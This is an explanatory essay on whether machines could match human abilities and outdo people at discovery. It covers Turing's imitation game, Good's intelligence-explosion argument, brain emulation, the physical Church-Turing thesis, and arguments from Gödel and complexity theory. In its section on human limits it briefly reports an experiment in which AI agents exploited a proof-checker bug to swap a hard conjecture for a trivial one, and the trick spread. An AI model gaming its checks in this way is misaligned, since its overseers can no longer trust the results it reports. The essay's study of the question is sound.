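# Could machines match most human capabilities and surpass people in discovery?

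## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do things that people need their minds for, such as proving theorems, holding a conversation or designing a computer chip. Researchers have disagreed since the field began about how capable such machines could become. Many hold that no law of physics, logic or computation stops a machine from doing what human minds do, or from discovering things that people could not. Svozil (2019), for example, wrote in *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* that there seems to be "no principle preventing intelligence beyond the human capacities".

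That sentence can stand for at least three different claims, which people often run together.

The most modest claim is that machines could match people in most cognitive activities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

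Another claim is that machines could surpass people in discovery, which means finding a true result, method or concept that is new to human knowledge. A machine could match most human capabilities without doing this, because most people never add anything to human knowledge. Surpassing people in one field also doesn't require matching them in most others. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, plays the board game Go better than any person but can do almost nothing else.

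The most far-reaching claim is that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems make the next improvements faster, and this feedback carries machines far past the human level. Its usual end point is superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers differ widely on how capable such a system must be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

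One can accept some of this and reject the rest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) argue in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that such growth is probable, but they too leave open whether anyone can build a human-level machine. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* describes a simpler possibility, in which machines overtake people gradually, one capability after another, without an explosion.

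### Turing's question

The modern debate goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon judged it too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if the interrogator often guesses wrong. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

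By "machine" he meant a digital computer: a store of information, a unit that carries out simple operations, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. This looks like a severe restriction, and Turing explained why it is not. Take any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. A table describes it completely, by listing the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. A digital computer with enough storage can hold that table and look up each step, so it can mimic the machine. Give it a different table and it mimics a different machine. A computer with this property is a universal computer. It follows that nobody has to survey every conceivable design. One can take a single computer and ask whether enough storage, enough speed and the right program would make it play the game well. (Brains do not jump between definite states, as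 Turing acknowledged. To extend the point to them one needs the physical Church-Turing thesis, the conjecture that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.)

Turing also specified that he meant "imaginable computers", not the ones in working order in 1950. This separates barriers in principle from practical obstacles. A barrier in principle is a law of physics, logic or computation that would stop every possible machine. Turing had found one himself, involving questions that describe a computer and ask, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" Every machine will answer at least one such question wrongly or not at all, however much memory and time it has.

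A practical obstacle is one of cost, missing data or lack of know-how. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a universal computer made of wheels and cards, ran into such obstacles in the nineteenth century, though no law of nature prevented it from being built. Turing judged that Babbage had all the essential ideas, but Babbage never completed the engine. It would have been about a hundred times slower than the computer Turing used in Manchester.

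The claim that no barrier exists in principle is therefore weaker than it may seem. It includes no date, and it would remain true even if nobody ever built the machine. It also doesn't imply unlimited power. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, insist that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

A second distinction, between capability and consciousness, comes from Turing's reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it has felt. Turing imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its sonnet line by line. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", it replies that this would not scan. Answering such questions well is a capability, something a system can reliably do and others can test. Feeling pleasure at having written the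 poem would take consciousness, and no transcript of the examination could settle whether the machine has it. The three claims are about capability only. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behavior alone, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The dispute over discovery is older than computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought this was a fair conclusion from the evidence she had. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, partly with signals of reward and punishment, so its teacher would often not know what was going on inside. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". In 1951, according to the timeline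 in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), he thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The founders of AI research inherited both the ambition and the phrase "in principle". In their 1955 proposal, quoted at the start of Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

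### Good's inference

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, turned these hopes into an argument about feedback. In his first full sketch of it, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, meaning progress far faster than ever before. He considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that are superb at retrieving information and uninspired at everything else, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

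The widely quoted version came three years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and people would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Quotations usually stop there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) includes Good's condition, "provided that the machine is docile enough".

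Good's guess for when the first ultraintelligent machine would be built was 1978 in the earlier paper and some time in the twentieth century in the later one. Both guesses were wrong. This suggests he underestimated the practical obstacles, but it has no bearing on whether such a machine is possible in principle.

Good's definition implies that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. It does not show that such a machine is possible, or that better design leads to still better design. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good only implied that the design step can be repeated. With the missing steps added, the argument rests on four premises, each of which raises its own questions.

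| Premise | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Machines can do the kinds of thinking that people do. | Could a machine do whatever a brain does? Do logic, complexity theory or the behavior of complex systems rule it out? What have machines matched so far? |
| People can build machines that surpass them, including in discovery. | Does learning from human examples hold machines to the human level? Have machines gone beyond people in mathematics, in experiments or in forming new concepts? Which limits of the human mind do they escape? |
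| A machine that designs better than its makers can build one that designs better still. | Do the returns to research hold up? Does progress continue once people can no longer follow or check the work? |
| The cycle can repeat often enough to go far beyond the human level. | What limits would bind any mind, and how far above the human level do they lie? |

Chalmers regards the step from better designer to better design as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence in one generation yields only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but the total gain never exceeds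 about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

Some critics doubt that "intelligence" is a single quantity. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't depend on this. It requires only a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. Whether the capacity for discovery rises with programming skill is then an empirical question. Chalmers thinks such a link is fairly likely for scientific ability and less likely for happiness.

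### Early and later stages

An intelligence explosion could start without new kinds of thinking. In its early stage, AI automates research that people already do, such as writing code, running experiments and trying variations on known methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, base their case on this kind of labor. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and that AI cognitive labor grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor. Once AI and human research efforts are similar in size, the total would surge, even if AI never had an idea that people couldn't have.

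In the later stage, AI relies on ideas and methods that people did not supply and might not have found. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", modeled on what people knew of the brain, but of the machines it would go on to design he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The claim about discovery matters most in this stage, because a machine that could only recombine human ideas would run out of material. Ord instead divides an explosion by the speed of growth, into a human-paced phase, an accelerating phase, a fast and steady phase and a final leveling-off. His boundaries need not match the one between the earlier and later stages, because research could run at machine speed for some time on ideas that people had already had.

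### Language models, agents and proofs in Lean

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. In the first stage of training, the network predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Each prediction receives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the average penalty.

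Training on prediction alone produces a system that continues text, so developers add further stages. They train the model on examples of good answers, and they let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever earned a reward, much as Turing had suggested for his child machine. The reward may come from human opinion or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. A model can also use more computation on a question by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

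An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal. The model outputs an action, such as running a program or searching a database. Software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next action. This loop can continue for hours or days, and many agents can divide a task among themselves.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. The checker accepts a proof only if each line follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or whether anyone understands it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what they intended.

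### Where human limits come in

Arguments about machines and discovery appeal constantly to the limits of the human mind, but they do so for quite different purposes.

Genewein and colleagues list several human limits that machines may not share: people read slowly, hold little in working memory, and cannot copy what they know into another head. A computer can duplicate an AI system exactly, including everything it has learned. Such limits are reasons to expect machines to surpass people.

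Others argue that machines could inherit human limits from their training data. Genewein and colleagues call one version of this worry the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on text containing only pre-Newtonian science, and they think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. If that is right, machines that learn from human work might stay within human concepts, however fast they read or think.

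People are also limited in what they can understand and check, and would be even if machine abilities had no ceiling. Developers improve a system by telling good results from bad ones, which becomes difficult once the results are better than anything people can produce for comparison. Automatic checks help, but only as far as they are sound. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents tried to alert the organizers.

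## Why might a machine be able to do whatever a brain does?

Good's argument assumes that machines can do the kinds of thinking that people do. The main reason to believe this is that brains already do that thinking, and brains appear to be physical objects that obey ordinary laws. One version of this reasoning is based directly on physics. Chalmers offers two others, based on brain emulation and evolution.

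### The argument from physics

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform as well as a brain.
4. Therefore some program would make a universal computer perform as well as a brain.

The claim about universal computers is called the physical Church-Turing thesis. It is easily confused with the original Church-Turing thesis of 1936, which holds that a Turing machine (Turing's idealized computer with unlimited memory) can calculate anything a clerk could calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Nature might contain processes that no clerk could imitate, so the arguments for the 1936 thesis do not support the physical one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out.

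In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) stated the physical thesis precisely, as the claim that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if the computer and the system, when prepared in the same way, produce each possible measurement result with the same probability. Operating by finite means requires each step to involve only a finite part of the machine and to follow a rule that can be written down in full.

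In this strict form, the principle fails for a Turing machine in classical physics. Classical quantities such as position vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch responded by describing a universal quantum computer, which he argued does satisfy the principle. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Oron Shagrir instead kept the Turing machine and required only that it simulate a system to any specified accuracy, which is enough for the argument about brains. Quantum computers may be faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer with unlimited resources could compute the same functions, as Ord (2024) notes in *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes*.

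What supports the thesis? Deutsch argued that his quantum computer can perfectly simulate any system whose state space has finitely many dimensions, which roughly means a system with a limited number of distinguishable states. The physics of black holes suggests that all real systems of limited size are like this. If a surface of area *A* encloses a system, the number of distinguishable states is at most

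*N* = exp(*Ac*³ / 4ħ*G*),

where *c* is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and *G* the gravitational constant. For a sphere 20 centimeters across, big enough to hold a brain, *N* is roughly e to the power 10⁶⁸. That is absurdly large, but it is finite.

The thesis also has no known counterexamples. Theorists have proposed many devices that would compute things a Turing machine can't, but *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) notes that nobody has shown that any of them could physically be built. Ord describes the thesis as the default hypothesis in both computer science and physics.

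The thesis remains unproved. Deutsch thought the question would stay open until physicists better understood the universe's states and dynamics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls it open. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the thesis, from strongest to weakest. The first covers every physical aspect of every system, the second covers the simulation of every system, and the third covers only the functions that physical computers compute. Nobody knows whether any of them is correct. The argument about brains relies on the second version, and only as it applies to brains.

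In one well-known challenge, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can take a computable starting state and produce behavior that no Turing machine can simulate. It is unclear whether nature ever allows such a starting state.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) raises a more sweeping challenge. It argues from the limits of formal proof that physical reality has "non-computational content" and that no computer could simulate the universe. *Provability vs. Execution* disputes this, I think correctly. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever stop, yet any universal computer can run such a machine step by step. Likewise, the universe would be impossible to simulate only if getting from one state to the next required settling an undecidable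 question.

### What would refute the thesis?

Deutsch insisted that his principle is empirical, even though no single experiment could refute it. There are infinitely many programs, so nobody could check that every one fails to simulate a given object. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which can also be tested only through other theories. If a physical theory contradicted the principle and then survived crucial tests, physicists would have to give the principle up.

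Ord works out what such a theory would have to permit. The Busy Beaver function, BB(*n*), is the longest running time among all Turing machines with *n* internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. Its first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and it eventually outgrows every function that a Turing machine can compute. Suppose a lamp flashed at intervals that grew faster than BB(*n*). One could run any *n*-state machine for the length of the *n*th interval, and if it had not stopped by then, it never would. The lamp would therefore make it possible to determine whether any such machine ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general, so the lamp's existence would refute the thesis.

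Nothing known about the brain resembles this lamp. The physicist Roger Penrose, however, believes that the brain exploits some uncomputable process. Chalmers points out that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build artificial systems that exploit the same process. If Penrose is right, the argument would fail for digital computers but not for machines in general.

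A simulation can match a brain's abilities without exactly tracking the particular brain it copied, as long as it keeps behaving like a healthy one. Small errors grow in a system as complicated as a brain, so the simulation would soon drift away from the original. But a real brain rerun with slightly different thermal noise would also drift from its earlier course, and it would be no less intelligent for that.

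The conclusion is only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone can find it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody could obtain the brain's equations and initial state.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers makes a bolder argument, because his is about what people will be able to do:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
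3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long" he means within centuries. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. Defeaters are things that stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest.

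One objection is that the brain is not a machine because a nonphysical mind steers it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong form this objection requires. Even if consciousness influences behavior, he sees little reason to think a machine could not reproduce that influence. He does not consider the matter entirely settled.

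An emulation of a brain would count as AI almost by definition. The argument is most likely to fail at the premise that humans will be able to build one. Chalmers supports this premise partly by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, but that shows at most that emulation is possible. He also cites the steady progress of neuroscience, and we can check how far that has come.

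### How far has brain emulation come?

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey, reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's behavior by reproducing the causes inside it. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

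Emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal. They also map the connections between neurons, usually by cutting a preserved brain into extremely thin slices and photographing them with an electron microscope. Then they build a computer model that fits both sets of data. By late 2025 the results looked like this:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded together | Models |
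|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for several animals | About half | A 136-neuron model with a simulated body that crawls toward a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80%, roughly once a second | Single circuits, and a robot that holds its position in moving water |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Much of the brain, but often without separating single cells | A whole-brain model that predicts feeding and grooming responses |
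| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter of cortex | Up to about 1 million | Detailed pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimeter of cortex, mostly unchecked | Very small samples, in patients | Feasibility tests near human scale, with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly is the most encouraging case. A team led by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the survey, built a model from the wiring map of more than 127,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Its neurons are very simple, and the team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the connections. They tuned it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends its feeding tube. The model then agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. So a wiring map alone can reveal a good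 deal about what a circuit does, though predicting these two kinds of response is far from reproducing everything a fly does.

No model yet reproduces everything the roundworm does, even though it has only 300 neurons and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. One reason is that the map is incomplete. When researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs, signals often failed to follow the routes the wiring suggested, because some travel chemically outside the mapped connections. Data are also scarce. A model trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, and extending this to roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

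Scale is a further problem for mammals. The cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At that price, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect that recording every neuron in a living mammalian brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning how structure determines function in small animals, then applying that knowledge to wiring maps of larger ones. It is unknown whether this will work or how much biological detail an emulation requires.

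None of these obstacles seems to make brain emulation impossible in principle, but they make Chalmers's claim that we will be capable of it "before long" much less secure than the claim that it is possible at all.

### How much computation would it take?

Computing power is a smaller problem than data for simulating a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. They base this on two simplified models, one that treats a neuron as a single point and one that divides it into five compartments. A whole mouse brain would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra, an Nvidia AI chip, is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need about four to seven chips.

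One can scale this up to a human brain, on the assumption that a human neuron costs as much to simulate as a mouse neuron:

- **Arithmetic:** 86 billion neurons × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The middle of this range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, that is 1,000 chips.
- **Memory:** 86 billion neurons × 15 to 30 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. At 288 gigabytes per chip, that is about 4,500 to 9,000 chips.

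Large AI data centers contain more chips than this. The chips would also have to exchange signals quickly enough, a requirement the calculation does not include. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks.

The result could be far too low if thought depends on details that these neuron models omit, such as the chemistry inside each cell or the brain's non-neuronal cells. It could also be far too high as an estimate of what AI needs. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without simulating neurons, and other mental abilities may have similar shortcuts.

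### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument does not require anyone to copy a brain:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical and nonmiraculous means.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, by varying what existed and keeping what survived and reproduced. People can plan, measure and learn from failures, so they should be able to produce it in machines much faster.

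Few scientists would dispute that evolution produced intelligence without miracles. The inference that human engineers could do the same is more doubtful, and Chalmers acknowledges two ways to resist it. One is that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Its success on Earth is weak evidence against this, because creatures able to ask the question exist only where evolution succeeded. Even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, its inhabitants would see that evolution had succeeded there.

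Or perhaps evolution needed a history too long and complex for anyone to duplicate. Over hundreds of millions of years, it tested enormous populations of animals with nervous systems in a real environment. Engineers might never have the resources to repeat that search.

I find the objection about search less worrying than it sounds, because engineers don't have to start where evolution did. They can study working brains, and they can transfer an improvement from one design to another without waiting for generations of offspring. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees also lived only some millions of years ago, so the final stretch to human intelligence was short by evolutionary standards. These considerations make the search look easier, but they aren't enough to estimate how much easier.

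Neither objection affects whether a machine could do what a brain does. No matter how much luck or how many resources the process required, it produced an arrangement of matter that thinks and runs on about 20 watts.

### The Chinese room

Some philosophers accept that a machine could copy everything the brain does, but they deny that it would have a mind. The most famous argument for this view is the Chinese room, which John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and these turn out to be excellent answers. To those outside, the room seems to contain a fluent speaker, but the person inside understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded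 that running a program is not enough for understanding.

Philosophers disagree about whether Searle's Chinese room argument is right. Chalmers, for example, thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But the claim that machines can match human capabilities doesn't depend on who is right. Searle's thought experiment has to assume that the room answers as well as a fluent speaker would, because poor answers would leave no puzzle about what was missing.

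Searle himself did not doubt that simulation was possible. In a 1992 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he asked whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations and replied that the answer was "demonstrably 'Yes'". (He derived this from the 1936 thesis about human calculation, which does not support it.)

One might reply that the hardest work, such as finding a new theorem, requires understanding. If so, a machine without understanding would visibly fail at that work.

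### Why possibility says nothing about cost or dates

A machine with the brain's capabilities is possible unless the brain relies on something that no machine could reproduce. This argument from physics ignores the resources such a machine would need. Ord stresses that the physical Church-Turing thesis is about machines with unlimited energy, storage and time. A brain contains on the order of 10²⁶ atoms. If each had only two possible states, an exact description of their joint quantum state could require 2 to the power 10²⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer that stored them all would satisfy the thesis, but nobody could ever build it. The estimate of a few thousand chips is so much lower only because it assumes that most of this detail is irrelevant to thought.

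The argument that a machine could do whatever a brain does also doesn't establish when that might happen. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He based this on the history of AI research and on his view that software was the main bottleneck.

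## Do logic, complexity theory or complex systems rule it out?

If the argument from physics is right, some program would make a computer perform as well as a brain. Some critics argue that no such program exists, because a theorem of logic shows that mathematicians can do something no computer can. Others accept that the program may exist but argue that nobody could ever find it, either because learning it would take too long or because minds are too complex to model mathematically.

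### Gödel's theorem

The argument from logic starts with Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In its modern form, Gödel's theorem is that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

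Gödel found such a statement by assigning numbers to formulas and proofs, which turns claims about proofs into claims about whole numbers. For any system *F*, he could then write an arithmetical statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* contains no proof of *G*. If *F* did prove *G*, a computer could check the proof. *F* is strong enough to reproduce that check, so it would also prove that a proof of *G* exists. But this is equivalent to the negation of *G*, so *F* would be inconsistent. If *F* is consistent, then, it contains no proof of *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

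In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument about people, which Penrose later developed. In outline:

1. Suppose a program could prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can prove. Those statements are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. *F* is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove its own statement *G*.
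4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. So the mathematician can prove something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

If this argument worked, it would work against every program. Adding *G* to the program as an axiom wouldn't help, because the enlarged system would have its own unprovable statement, which the mathematician could also see is true.

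The flaw is in step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent.

This is no great problem for the usual axioms of arithmetic, because mathematicians can prove them consistent by using stronger assumptions about sets, and a computer can use the same assumptions. But the *F* in Lucas's argument is a complete description of how a mathematician reasons. It might run to millions of pages, and nobody could tell by reading it that it contained no contradiction. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians who could prove the conditional statement, but not the consistency of their own reasoning, would be in the same position as the program.

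Even experts misjudge whether a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that those laws led to a contradiction. Such mistakes also make step 2 doubtful. A program that copied a mathematician, mistakes included, might well correspond to an inconsistent system, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent ones.

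In 1950, eleven years before Lucas, Turing had already pointed out that although every machine has questions it cannot answer, people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. In a 1947 lecture he had said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that the logician Solomon Feferman was also wary of assuming that people are infallible.

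Penrose's version is more careful. In a passage quoted in the essay *Paradigms for computation*, he concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound calculation procedure", where a sound procedure is one that yields only truths. That may well be correct, but they could still be using a sound procedure that they cannot know to be sound, or a slightly unsound one. Penrose finds both possibilities implausible, though neither conflicts with any theorem.

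Penrose also tried to close the gap with another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In it, mathematicians who are certain of their own soundness suppose, for the sake of argument, that they are equivalent to *F*. They infer that *F* is sound, and that it remains sound when they add this supposition to it. The Gödel statement of the enlarged system must then be true. But they have just derived that statement from the supposition, which the enlarged system should be unable to do. Penrose concludes that they cannot be equivalent to *F*, whatever *F* is. Chalmers, reviewing the book in 1995, traced the contradiction to the mathematicians' certainty about their own soundness. Any reasoner with that certainty and enough logic will reach a contradiction, whether or not it is a machine, so the certainty must be given up, and Penrose's argument fails without it.

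Gödel's theorem limits every computer that proves theorems. Lucas and Penrose argued that people escape this limit, but they did not show it.

### The proof that human behavior is too hard to learn

A program might exist but be unattainable in practice. Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, *n*. Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. For intractable problems, the time grows faster than any such power, often like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

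In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a machine could therefore do it in principle. But they offer a proof that learning to behave like a person from human data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with as many error-free examples of human behavior as she likes and any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

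They call her task AI-by-Learning. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* bits, with something a person might do in it. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviors and *Bₛ* the smaller set of human-like behaviors in situation *s*. Someone who picked a behavior at random would succeed with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that does slightly better:

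Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success, δ(*n*), meets the same condition. Suppose that 8 of 1,024 possible behaviors are human-like, that *n* is 100 and that the margin is 1/*n*². Choosing a behavior at random would then produce a human-like one 0.78 percent of the time, and a program that behaved like a person 0.8 percent of the time would pass. If even this is intractable, building a convincing imitation of a person should be too.

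The proof links AI-by-Learning to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of sample pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of length at most *k* always predicts *y* from *x*, or no program that short predicts *y* appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to work out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. This means that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

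Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behavior, set *K* equal to *k*, and run her method on the samples. If a perfect short program exists, she has a fair chance of finding a program that clearly beats a coin toss, but if none exists, no program she finds can do so. By running the method many times and testing each result on fresh samples, she could tell whether a perfect short program exists. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Almost all complexity theorists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

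Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that learning one mental capacity at a time would not help, because a fast way to learn and combine the pieces would be a fast way to learn the whole, which the theorem excludes.

### What the proof leaves out

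The reduction is valid only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from *any* samples that a fast procedure could generate, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance are unrelated to human behavior, so a method could be excellent at learning human behavior but useless on these pairs, and would then not solve the NP-hard problem. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s.

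Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by replacing "human behavior" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The same steps would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same method could even prove that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

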